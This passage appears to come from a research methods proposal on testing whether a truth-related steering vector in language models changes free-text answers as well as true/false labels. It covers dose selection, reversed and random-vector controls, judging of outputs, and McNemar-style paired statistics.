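Choosing where to add the vector is harder, because the end of a statement is a possible position in a True/False prompt but a question contains no statement. One option that can be used in every format is to steer at every token of the prompt and the output. In the label test, this also directly changes the probability of the word "TRUE", so that format needs a second run with steering only at the end of the statement.

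Researchers could use a separate set of statements to pick the smallest dose that closes, say, 80% of the gap between true and false labels, then keep everything fixed from then on. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used a similar procedure for seven behaviours in four models, choosing the layer first and then the strongest useful dose that stayed within a limit on lost benchmark accuracy. Across 109 settings, the average gain in the probability of the intended option was 0.125 on the data used for choosing and 0.124 on new data. Fixing the layer and dose in advance evidently reduces the effect very little as long as the format stays the same.

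Retuning the dose for each format would answer a different question. It would show whether *some* dose of the vector can change written answers, not whether the intervention that flips labels also changes them. Retuning can also turn noise into an effect. Suppose the vector does nothing to written answers, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The best of eight independent measurements will then show a gain of about 2.7 points on average. (Neighbouring doses give similar results, so the real figure would be lower.)

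Testing the chosen dose on new questions removes this bias. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) choose the dose on half of the instructions and evaluate it on the other half. But the result would still be about a dose chosen for written answers.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithSteer-BENCH* for using a single dose, because nobody will recalibrate a steering vector for every new prompt. In one of their tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering raised a score for avoiding or producing hallucination, the target behaviour, from 0.59 to 0.78. Changing the role in the prompt lowered the score to 0.67 at the same dose. All of their tests are multiple choice, so they don't show how a fixed dose carries over to free text.

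Publishing results for a range of doses in every format is still useful after the main test, because small pushes add up over a long answer.

### What to compare the vector with

Every format needs the same comparisons. The cheapest is to reverse the vector. If $\Delta_+$ is the change from adding it and $\Delta_-$ the change from subtracting it, then

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}.$$

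The common part is the effect that steering has with either sign, and it usually reflects general disturbance. The table applies this to Raj's open-ended results, where a judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
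| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Subtracting the hallucination vector raised hallucination just as much as adding it did. Someone who had only added it might have concluded that it works. For a truth direction, though, a lack of opposite effects is not conclusive, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that truth and falsehood may not be exact opposites in the activations.

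The random directions should match the learned vector in the size of their side effects, measured for example by KL divergence on neutral text. Luo and colleagues matched 320 random vectors to their learned vector in this way. On average, the random vectors moved the score in the same direction as the learned one, and 26.5% as far. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so if reversing a vector reversed its effect, the average would be close to zero. Disturbing the model must therefore have raised the score by itself. Raj's random vectors had almost no average effect, possibly because Raj averaged over both steering directions, which would cancel such a shift.

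One random vector isn't enough as a baseline, because it can change the outputs too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of one type of output by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering with the learned vector raised the rate by 23.7 points with one sign and lowered it by 17.8 with the other. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17.1 and −24.4 points.

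Another common control shuffles the labels before averaging, but this may not remove the original direction. If most pairs of examples differ along roughly the same line, shuffling shrinks the average and may flip it, yet the vector still points along that line once it is scaled back up. A quarter of Luo and colleagues' shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one.

An answer-trained direction shows what steering can achieve on these questions. It should come from other questions with right and wrong answers, and use the same layer and the same side effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a ratio that fits this purpose:

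$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{\text{effect of the transferred vector}}{\text{effect of a vector from the target setting}}.$$

If the statement-trained direction raises the share of correct answers by 1 percentage point and the answer-trained direction raises it by 5, the ratio is 0.2. If both directions have little effect, the ratio means little, and the failure isn't evidence of a problem specific to statement-trained directions.

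The last comparison uses a plain instruction such as "Answer truthfully" and no steering. In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method at working a given concept into long replies. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) later got much better results from sparse autoencoders on the same benchmark by choosing features more carefully, so such rankings depend on how much work goes into each method. The instruction shouldn't mention "I don't know", or it will mainly change how often the model abstains.

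### Judging what the model writes

Each generated answer should go into one of four groups: correct, wrong, abstained or incoherent. A single score can hide which of these changed. AxBench, for instance, rates the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2 and takes the harmonic mean. Two ratings of 2 and one of 1 give 1.5, whether the lower rating is for the concept or the fluency.

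Incoherent answers have to stay in the count. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each set never ended. All 12 were from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. Removing them makes the comparison among the remaining replies cleaner, but leaves some of the damage from steering uncounted.

The judge should see the replies in random order, each with its question and a reference answer, but not the condition that produced it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that a model's grades match human grades more closely when it has a reference answer. Even fairly small judge models agreed with human graders almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

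People should still grade a sample from every condition, because steered text can be odd in ways that confuse a judge. Gao and colleagues' judges agreed well with human scores on 180 blinded replies, with a correlation of 0.93. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy) of 0.80, but it scored 0.56, so they relied on three human raters for their main result.

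### Testing pairs of answers

The model answers each question with and without steering, so a paired test is possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues' framework includes a step for scoring such pairs. In an invented example with 400 questions, the statement-trained vector turns 36 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, a net gain of 16 answers, or 4 percentage points.

The other 344 questions have the same result both times, so they don't help decide whether steering does more good than harm. If it did equal amounts of both, each of the 56 changes would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts, $b$ and $c$, on this basis:

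$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-20)^2}{56} = \frac{256}{56} = 4.57, \qquad p \approx 0.03.$$

A random vector with the same side effect turns 22 wrong answers right and 18 right answers wrong. This is a gain of 1 point, with $\chi^2 = 16/40 = 0.4$ and $p \approx 0.53$.

Showing that the learned and random vectors differ in effect requires comparing them directly, on the questions that one steered run gets right and the other gets wrong. A significant result for the learned vector and a non-significant result for the random one don't establish that difference. The first test only compares the learned vector with no steering, so some of the vector's gain could come from disturbing answers that were nearly tied.

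The learned vector is ahead by 12 answers, but the four counts don't reveal how many questions the two runs disagree on. This depends on how often both vectors correct the same wrong answer or spoil the same right one:

| Changes in common | Questions where the runs disagree | $\chi^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 144/96 = 1.50 | 0.22 |
| 22 | 52 | 144/52 = 2.77 | 0.10 |
| 40 (the maximum) | 16 | 144/16 = 9.00 | 0.003 |

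The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the learned vector also produces at least 30 of the random vector's 40 changes. Researchers therefore need to publish the results for each question, or at least this direct comparison. In the middle case, an experiment would need roughly 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points.

If $k$ out of $B$ random vectors do at least as well as the learned one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random vectors and 0.005 with 199. To account for the choice of questions as well, researchers can subtract the random vectors' average success on each question from the learned vector's and resample the questions many times. Sadeghi and Becker resampled questions in a similar way.

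A small number of samples may not reveal that the model can produce a fact. If the model gives the correct answer 15% of the time, five samples will miss it in 44% of cases, while twenty will miss it in only 4%. With enough samples, researchers can report results separately for questions the model sometimes answers correctly.

Using the same facts in every format also makes it possible to compare steering's effects fact by fact, which averages don't show. Tan and colleagues found that, for several behaviours, steering moved almost half of the individual inputs the wrong way. If a vector changes the model's judgement of facts, the written answers should change mainly on the facts whose labels also moved.

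### What different results would mean

In this table, an effect means a change clearly larger than that of random directions with the same side effect.

| Pattern | Most likely reading | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on labels | The vector or the dose is wrong for this model, and the other formats can't be interpreted | Repeat the original label experiment |
| Large effect on labels, none elsewhere | The vector promotes a label word, or changes a judgement that the model doesn't use to answer | Reversed labels, and the parcel task with a sender's note |
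| Labels and scored answers change, written answers don't | The push on answers is real but too small to change which one the model gives | Questions with nearly tied answers |
| More abstentions, no more correct answers | The vector changes the type of reply, not the facts in it | Questions that the model answers correctly without steering |
| Both signs make answers worse | General disturbance | A lower dose, as a separate experiment |
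| More correct written answers, no change in the later step | The effect is limited to direct questions | The control prompt that states the country |
| More correct answers and more correct later steps, with the opposite sign doing the reverse | The direction from statements affects how the model uses facts | New topics and other models |
| Only the answer-trained direction improves answers | Steering can help, but the direction from statements lacks what is needed | The angle between the two directions |
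| Only the instruction improves answers | The model can do better, but not with a fixed vector at this layer and dose | Other layers, as a separate experiment |
| Nothing improves answers | The model may not know these facts, so the test can't tell the directions apart | Questions whose right answer turns up in repeated samples |
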